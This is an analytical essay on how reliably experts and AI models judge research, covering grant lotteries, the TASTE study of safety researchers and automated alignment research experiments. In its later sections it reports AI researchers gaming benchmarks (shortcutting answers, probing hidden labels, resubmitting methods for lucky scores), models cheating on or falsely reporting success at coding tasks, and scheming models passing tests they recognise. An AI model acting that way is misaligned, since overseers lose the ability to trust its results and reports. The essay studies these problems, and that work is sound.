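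The evidence therefore favours funding the clearly outstanding proposals, rejecting the clearly weak ones, and drawing lots for the rest, as many New Zealand respondents suggested and SNSF already does. Reviewers identify the best and worst proposals reasonably well but are bad at choosing among those in between. This compromise saves less work than a wide lottery, because reviewers still have to score every proposal and applicants still gain by polishing theirs.

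### What nobody has tested

No funder seems to have randomly assigned similar proposals to a lottery or a panel's ranking and then followed the research long enough to compare its value. The Volkswagen Foundation came closest, with a small programme and simple measures of output. The lotteries described here mostly award small grants or decide a few borderline applications for larger ones, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a funder the size of NIH chose most of its projects by lottery from a wide pool.

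No one has tested the central prediction of the contest model. A funder could test it by varying the share of proposals that qualify for the draw and recording how long applicants spend writing. It could also tell only some applicants about the lottery, to see whether the others propose safer projects, although this might be hard to keep secret or justify.

Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues call for controlled studies across several funders in *Research funder's handbook*, and warn that effects on research take years to appear. In the meantime, a funder that draws lots could record reviewers' scores for every proposal in the pool. New Zealand's yes-or-no votes don't provide such scores. The draw ignores the scores, so low-scoring proposals would be as likely to win as high-scoring ones. If the high-scoring winners later produced no better research than the low-scoring ones, the funder would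 have good evidence that ranking those proposals had been a waste of time.

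## Can experts or AI models tell good AI safety research from bad?

Like grant reviewers, AI safety researchers agree only weakly about which proposals in their field are better. They agree more on a small set of clear cases, but even on those, most AI models predict the researchers' choices no better than chance. These findings are all about experts' opinions, and in an experiment where researchers carried out the proposed ideas, reviewers' opinions changed once they saw the results.

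AI safety research is work to understand, prevent and reduce risks from AI systems. Some of its tasks, such as making a model fail a security test less often, are crisp, meaning they have a clear criterion of success. Others, such as choosing between two research proposals, are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criterion and competent experts may disagree on them. AI developers hope to automate some of this research, and they would need people or models that can tell which projects are worth doing.

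### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety proposals, so they first had to find out how far researchers agree about them. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote questions that could have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. One of the final 45 questions was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers never thought to test. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Automatic grading and a final selection with human feedback cut these to three per question, or 135 in total, each under 300 words.

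Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and individually submitted revised scores.

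Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not spoken to each other about the proposals. This is a better test than agreement within a pair, because the mock NIH panels showed that people who discuss an application come to agree with each other even if another panel would disagree with them. Before discussion, researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal in 53% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

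The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that this comes to about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time. Grant reviewers typically spend about five hours on a proposal, although grant proposals are much longer.

The proposals were also similar, because the same model wrote them all and the grading had removed the weaker ones. This narrow range of quality probably lowered agreement. Of the 1,071 overall scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. The 53% therefore shows that researchers could hardly separate similar proposals at a quick reading, but they might still be able to separate good safety research from bad across the full range.

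### What 53% agreement means

The grant studies report correlations between reviewers' scores, not how often reviewers agree on which of two proposals is better, but a formula connects the two. Suppose two researchers' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, and both researchers compare the same two randomly picked proposals, A and B.

1. Let x be the first researcher's score for A minus the score for B, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The second researcher's difference also has a correlation of r with x, so it equals r·x + √(1 − r²)·y, where y is independent of x and has the same bell-shaped distribution.
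2. Plot x and y as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
3. The first researcher prefers A if the point is on one side of a line through the centre. The second prefers A if it is on one side of another such line. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r).
4. The researchers disagree only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which make up arccos(r)/π of the plane.

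This gives

agreement = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For 53% agreement, arcsin(r) is 0.03π, so the correlation r is about 0.09. That is close to the 0.08 from the experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed mostly strong NIH proposals, and well below the 0.26 for all applications to the Austrian Science Fund. Even a correlation of 0.26 would produce agreement on only 58% of pairs. Reviewers who agree on only slightly more than half of pairs can therefore be about as reliable as those who award real grants.

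The conversion is approximate because Baig and colleagues left out ties between TASTE's whole-number scores. This removes some of the closest pairs and makes agreement look slightly higher than the formula assumes. The sample is also small. Even if all 370 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 58%, which corresponds to a correlation between slightly below zero and 0.25. The comparisons reuse the same scores, so the true interval is wider.

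### How agreement rose to 77%

Discussion alone did not increase agreement between the pairs. Only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion showed clear agreement:

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The 68% agreement rate comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. In the other 288, researchers agreed about 44% of the time, which is no better than chance. Filtering by confidence selected the roughly one-fifth of judgments that other researchers were likely to share, but didn't make the rest more reliable.

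Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For proposals written for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%, although the 83% comes from only 18 comparisons.

Agreement could rise that much without the researchers judging any more accurately. Two points is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two scores in TASTE. If two researchers' scores had a correlation of 0.5, they would agree on 67% of random pairs, but on about 86% of the pairs that the first researcher scored that far apart, because errors of the same size are less likely to reverse a wider gap.

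To get enough pairs for a test, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. This gave them 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher whose preference was being tested. That researcher preferred the higher-scoring proposal in 77% of cases.

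Other ways of estimating this figure give somewhat different results. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most common proposals. All of these estimates may be a little high, because the team tested its filters on the same scores it used to estimate agreement. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferences, and one supplied 38.

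TASTE discarded unclear pairs, which is a sensible way to build a test. But funders and research managers have to choose among all the proposals they receive, and most of those choices resemble the discarded pairs.

### Discussion or averaging?

Baig and colleagues checked whether averaging two researchers' scores, which is faster than discussion, would have worked as well. Before discussion, the judgments that researchers were strongly confident about had 59% agreement with the other pair. Averaging each researcher's scores on these judgments with their discussion partner's gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% for strong judgments after discussion. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information that the separate scores don't contain.

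This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The 57% comes from 44 comparisons and the 68% from 58, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The formulas above imply that averaging the scores of two equally reliable researchers should raise agreement only from 59% to about 61%, which a sample this small couldn't detect. Researchers could also change their confidence after talking. If some discovered they had misread something and lowered their confidence from strong to medium, the remaining strong judgments would agree more often even if nobody had changed a score.

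For all seven researchers who gave strong judgments after discussion, agreement was higher than for their first opinions. But one researcher accounts for 30 of the 58 comparisons, and the others had at most eight each. That one researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

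| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work in new settings | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
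| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or from not knowing earlier work, which a short conversation can often fix. The two largest causes, which together account for 44% of the disagreements, are harder to resolve. In one case, one researcher favoured a proposal to check whether attacks on a model leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. After talking, they understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

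The shares are rough because the same model summarised the discussions, proposed the categories and assigned the cases. The grant studies left open whether reviewers notice different facts or weigh the same facts differently, and the shares offer some evidence that both happened often in these discussions.

Baig and colleagues suggest that future studies give researchers only proposals from their own narrow specialities. This might prevent some of the mistakes but may not increase agreement, because topic specialists in the Norwegian grant records disagreed more than other reviewers did.

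### How well AI models predict the researchers

The team gave 19 AI models the 92 pairs, along with the researchers' scoring instructions, and asked which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 was right most often, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro least often, at 41%. The average was 52%.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result could be luck. But other results suggest it isn't entirely luck. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose two proposals were written for different questions, when it could see those questions. Another model, Kimi K3, reached 66% when Baig and colleagues added examples of the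 researchers' past judgments, although the examples made some other models worse.

Models did badly on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in only 31% of these pairs when given the question and 47% without it. Hiding the question improved five leading models' scores by 17 percentage points on average. Models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but their written explanations often relied on it.

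The order of the proposals also influenced many models. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order, Qwen3.7-Max's estimate of which proposal the researcher preferred moved by 25 percentage points on average. Part of that is inconsistency, since its estimate moved by 16 points when it saw the same order twice. Fable 5's estimate moved by about 4 points whether or not the order changed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also reports that swapping two options changes many models' answers. Its test of judgment in long research and engineering tasks counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders.

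Baig and colleagues also asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more practical. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less practical (−0.29 to −0.42), so they did not penalise novelty, at least as the models rated it. The models' own preferences had little connection with novelty and mostly matched their judgements of which proposal was more important.

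The TASTE scores date from August 2026, and newer models have done well on a related task whose results can be measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each expert or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

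Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. A model can try an idea, see the score and adjust, whereas on TASTE it has to judge a project that nobody has started. Their result is strong evidence that models can direct research on tasks like these, but it doesn't show that models can choose well among safety proposals. It's also unclear how much of the models' poor performance on TASTE comes from weak judgment and how much from trying to predict a few individuals' opinions.

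### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Some safety research consists mainly of argument, for example about how a future AI system might reason. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) propose that experts can assess individual arguments on such questions even when nobody can establish which conclusion is right. They collected texts that defend a position, along with critiques of each text, and rated every critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central the point it attacks is to the position.

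In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises presented as purely factual: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. The first critique was that the belief about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because reporting someone's moral belief is a factual statement. Calling all her beliefs true does endorse the moral ones, and another critique that made this point got 0.95, 1 and 1.

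To test agreement, four to six people separately rated 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a combined measure before the discussion, and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

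The final agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the raters discussed the critiques with one another and no second group judged the same ones. A more informative step came earlier, when Cooper rechecked most of their own first ratings before seeing any other person's, with AI models' ratings available for comparison. This reduced the gap between Cooper's ratings and the final average from 0.12 to 0.08, and Cooper thought the second look had helped much more than the AI ratings. At least in this set, much of the initial disagreement seems to have come from passing errors that one person could correct alone. In the large grant studies, no reviewer scored the same proposal twice, so those studies couldn't measure the effect of rechecking.

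The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments. Epoch AI, which publishes models' results on it, measures the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, and reports that the highest achievable value is probably about 0.85. That implies much better agreement among these experts than among grant reviewers or in TASTE, probably for several reasons. The dataset includes many plainly bad critiques, so quality varies widely. Raters can judge a critique from its text alone, without predicting whether an experiment will work. They also shared a detailed rubric, and most worked on the project together, so they may share some errors too.

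These ratings make up 60% of the score in the index presented in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Another 20% comes from checking whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally), which cover situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself.

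Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index as of August 10, 2026, with 73.6 out of an estimated achievable maximum of 91. The best models' scores had risen steadily since late 2024. But Opus 5 scored only 51% on TASTE, so the ability to rate arguments didn't carry over to predicting which proposals researchers prefer. The index is also a limited measure of good judgment, because a model can be consistent and still wrong, and the ratings of arguments are again experts' opinions.

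### Matching the experts and being right

A simple calculation shows how far agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% then means each researcher is right about 87% of the time. Even 53% agreement would mean each is right about 62% of the time, so weak agreement doesn't make experts' opinions worthless.

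Now suppose that the researchers share a mistaken assumption that affects 40% of pairs, for example that a fashionable technique will work on future models. On those pairs, each of them picks the worse proposal 87% of the time. They would still agree in 77% of cases, but each would pick the better proposal in only about 57% of pairs. A model that always chose the better proposal would score 57% on TASTE, less than Fable 5 did. Nothing suggests that safety researchers' shared errors are this large, but errors of this size wouldn't show up in agreement figures.

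Unreliable judges also make it hard to compare people's ideas with AI systems' ideas. In a side study, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between human-written proposals and proposals from the team's own AI system. The researchers chose each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. If their choices were mostly noise, the result would have been close to 50% even if one kind of proposal had been clearly better.

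Baig and colleagues had also entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round in December 2025, without telling the people who ranked them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. Two proposals are too few to show much about quality, especially since the team had picked them from 40.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a larger comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). More than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, either wrote ideas or reviewed them. The reviewers, who weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each idea, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

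*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested what happened when people carried out such ideas. Human or AI ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the original gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With only 43 projects, the evidence that the gap closed is stronger than the evidence that it reversed.

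Random assignment makes this good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. A plan can sound original and still depend on a method that doesn't work, and reviewers could see that only once someone had tried it. A system that learned to predict the first set of reviews would have learned to score the AI ideas higher, although they later lost their lead.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer AI-written proposals. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of them blind with human papers published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which *IdeaTaste* interprets as a sign that the models chose weaker directions, not that they found opportunities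 people had missed. But "expected success" is again the experts' forecast, and the published papers had an advantage because they described research that had already worked.

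## Do the findings about peer review carry over to automated alignment research?

The findings about peer review apply to only part of automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make AI systems behave as intended, with little human direction. Such systems have already outscored human researchers on tasks with a measurable goal, where the work was judged mostly by benchmarks (standard tests with a score). The weaknesses of human reviewers matter more for questions that no benchmark can settle, such as whether a stronger model will be safe. Mistakes about those questions may also be harder to find and correct than mistakes in grant review.

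### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working at Anthropic on the open problem of how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

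The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong student would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the student instead trains on the teacher's answers and reaches 70%, it has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat data and recovered 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude designed and ran their own experiments, shared results on a forum, and recovered 97% of the gap in five days. The copies worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the people only adjusted existing methods and worked far fewer hours.

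The results carried over to some new problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was half a percentage point, which could easily be noise.

The automated researchers also gamed the measure, in ways none of the people had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and had the student pick it without consulting the teacher. On coding problems, some ran the code to see whether it worked instead of training the student to judge it. Others extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

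### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second, broader experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five automated researchers read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. A training run took about half an hour.

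Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result. They combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would therefore score 0, while an arithmetic mean would give 60%.

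Anthropic reported in August that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computing used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

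Each human idea got one attempt, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but Claude did only 20% better than the best human proposal. If noise in the score had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. That could explain a good part of Claude's lead over the best human proposal, but probably not all of it.

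A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure.

The check for side effects was loose. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, shows that all ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. They passed because the test was so small that only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points would have disqualified a method.

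### What the benchmarks decided

Both experiments used well-defined tasks, with benchmark scores as the measure of success. For the April experiment, Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not as neat.

On a crisp task, nobody has to predict which idea will work. The automated researchers succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, while many ideas that sounded principled did not work. In August, runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than runs in which Claude chose its own. A grant panel has to choose because it cannot pay for every project, but a laboratory that can test hundreds of ideas at half an hour each has much less need for reviewers who can spot the good ones in advance.

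People still had to decide what to measure. When the automated researchers in August worked against a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the result depended on someone choosing several good benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks used a language model as the grader, which is closer to peer review than to a test with fixed answers. In the final test, a set of simulated conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the models and graded them. A blind spot common to Claude models could therefore have affected the researcher, the monitor and the judge at once.

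That problem is worse in a smaller trial from the same study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. The simulated conversations were both Sonnet 5's target and the measure of success, so the score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Fuzzy questions

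Leike wrote about the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in November 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge even without clear criteria. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people do reliably without being able to state the rule. The paper's concern is "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

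A test result from one model may not hold for a stronger one. Suppose a training method cuts deception on a benchmark from 40% of answers to 5% in a small model, and the developer wants to know whether the next, more capable model will deceive people when it matters. The developer can't safely test this by putting that model in a position to cause serious harm, so someone has to judge how far the benchmark result applies. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists whether a technique will keep working on smarter models among the problems that are hard to turn into a number.

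Choosing the number is also a fuzzy task. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although the people who run experiments usually do it. Cotton-Barratt also points out that developers may be better at training well-behaved systems than at measuring how well-behaved they are. In that case, automated researchers that maximized a flawed measure could produce a worse system than developers who followed their best judgment.

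Tasks that look well defined also involve judgment calls. An automated researcher that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. These choices are scattered through the work, so reviewers would have trouble checking them all.

### Can people judge the results?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical work. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether the explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

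Carlsmith groups most experimental alignment research with normal science and expects people to judge it about as well. Researchers can test an interpretation with another experiment, and experiments on AI models are faster than those in biology. Carlsmith expects people to be worse at judging conceptual alignment research, because conceptual fields have a poor record of reaching agreement. This research includes threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Automated empirical research could help by testing ways to evaluate it.

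Carlsmith's comparison with normal science relies on evidence that sciences make clear progress and experts come to agree. That happens over years, as other laboratories build on a result or fail to repeat it. Reviewers' first verdicts are much less dependable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that reviewers miss most errors that experimenters insert into papers, and that large projects failed to reproduce a substantial share of published results in psychology and experimental economics. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports trusting automated empirical work that others have had time to test, but gives less reason to trust quick judgments of new results.

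Leike makes a more direct case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), arguing that alignment researchers should be able to understand a human-level automated researcher's work because it is in their own field. This has held so far. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking Claude's methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. But being able to understand research isn't enough to judge it consistently. Grant reviewers and the safety researchers in TASTE also read proposals in their own fields, and still agreed only weakly. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025.

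People also know less about an automated researcher than about a colleague. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, which lets them relax some checks. The 412 scientists who reviewed NIH proposals agreed most about the applicant, but judging the applicant doesn't help reviewers choose between 100 outputs from the same AI system.

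### Five reasons why errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, expect automated alignment research to develop in two stages. At first, people would set the goals and interpret the results. Later, AI systems would do most of that too, and people would resemble a funding body that evaluates what its grants have produced. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes could be harder to find than in human research, even if no AI system sabotages the work.

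**Optimisation pressure.** Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which teaches the systems to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people miss. Suppose a system makes 50 errors that reviewers would catch and 50 that they would not, and training removes 45 of the first kind. Reviewers would then miss 50 of the remaining 55 errors, or 91%, up from half. Training has done no harm so far, because the number of undetected errors is still 50. But reviewers who find only five errors may wrongly conclude that few are left. Training does harm if it also teaches the system to disguise errors that reviewers would otherwise catch.

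AI systems can make mistakes that a person wouldn't make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an automated researcher testing whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals might name the file "scheming_test.py". The model could see the name and behave well for the test. A reviewer who thought to check the file name could correct this in seconds. The surprise hacks in the April experiment are real examples of unfamiliar mistakes, although the team did find them.

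**Correlated research.** Copies of one model share their training and may repeat one another's mistakes. The experiments offer some support for this. In April, automated researchers without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. But similar ideas are not necessarily wrong, and human researchers follow trends too. Scores in August kept rising even though the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

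A safety assessment could draw on far more studies than people have time to compare, so they could more easily miss an assumption that many of the studies share. Reviewers under pressure to get through many studies may also read less carefully.

A method for aligning a system far more capable than people may depend on concepts that people don't have, so they couldn't follow the argument for it. This is a forecast; Wen and colleagues found the methods from April understandable, but they expect hard-to-verify methods to appear eventually if developers reward only results.

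The third reason seems the most important, because it weakens a safeguard that works for human research. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have good judgment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that models trained on similar data make correlated errors and rate their own outputs more favourably. Human reviewers miss a lot, but they are less likely than AI reviewers to make the same errors as an AI author.

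### How ten sound papers can give false confidence

Errors of this kind can add up even when every paper is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on one unproven theory of how AI systems behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they appear.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Ten papers each report one test, which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten.

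If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The chance that the model is scheming would then fall from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

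and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. The developer who treats the papers as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 90.

More papers based on the same theory would barely change the 9%, just as extra reviewers cannot remove an error they all share. One equally informative test that doesn't depend on the theory would lower that figure to about 5%. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to safety, but to do better, a developer has to know which assumptions the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone will identify all of these assumptions.

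### Picking the best of 100 outputs

Automated research makes it easy to produce many outputs and keep the one that reviewers like best, but this selection improves quality less than the winner's score suggests. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs and one reviewer scores each with a reliability of 0.2. The simple model of scores gives this reliability when quality has a variance of 1 and reviewer error has a variance of 4.

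1. The scores have a variance of 5, so their standard deviation is √5, or 2.24.
2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.5 × 2.24, or 5.6 points.
3. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance, so on average it accounts for a fifth of the winner's lead, or 1.1 points. The other 4.5 points are luck.

Quality has a standard deviation of 1, so the top-scoring output is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in quality, although its score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score. Choosing it is clearly better than choosing at random, but the best output would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

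A second reviewer would expose the exaggeration, because the winner's second score would average only 1.1 points above the mean. The unseen benchmarks in the August experiment served a similar purpose, and benchmark scores are presumably far more reliable than one reader's opinion.

The second reviewer is less help if the system has learned to be persuasive. Suppose that persuasiveness, which impresses every reviewer regardless of merit, makes up 1 of the 4 units of error variance. With one reviewer, the winner's quality is still 1.1 points above the mean, but its persuasiveness is also 1.1 points above. A second reviewer would score it 2.2 points above the mean on average, and half of that lead would be persuasiveness. Averaging more reviews makes the difference plainer:

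| Reviews of each output | Winner's quality if all error is luck | Winner's quality if a quarter of the error is persuasiveness | Winner's persuasiveness in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The loss is greater if the system's weaker work tends to be more persuasive. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and persuasiveness, one reviewer's favourite would be only about 0.6 standard deviations better than average.

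Training can also make outputs more persuasive. Suppose reviewers accept any output that scores more than one standard deviation above the original mean. At first, 16% of outputs pass, and their average quality is 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. If training then makes every output persuasive enough to score one standard deviation higher, without improving its quality, half of the outputs pass and the average quality of those that pass falls to 0.4. The reviewers would see scores rise and might think the research had improved.

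There is some evidence that AI systems learn to look successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing, and says some training may reward apparent success. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Neither source measures how much persuasiveness raises human reviewers' scores for research, so the size of the effect in the table is an assumption.

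### Finished research and grant proposals

The comparison with a funding body is too pessimistic in one respect, because an automated researcher can hand over results, code and data instead of a plan, which lets other people or AI systems repeat the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that most published computational results are never rerun because doing so would take a person days or weeks, but AI agents have already tried to reproduce calculations from more than a hundred papers.

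Automated research also leaves better records. Funders rarely learn what rejected proposals would have produced, but automated researchers can try even unpromising ideas and record every failure. A laboratory could ask experts to rank several hundred ideas, run them all, and measure how well the rankings predict the results. Running every idea would avoid the range restriction that weakens the grant studies.

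Rerunning a study can confirm that a method raised a model's honesty score, but not that the score measures honesty or that a stronger model would behave the same way. In April, the methods worked on small models and the scores were real. The team then found that one method gave no clear benefit on a commercial model, but it could find this out only because the test was safe to run.

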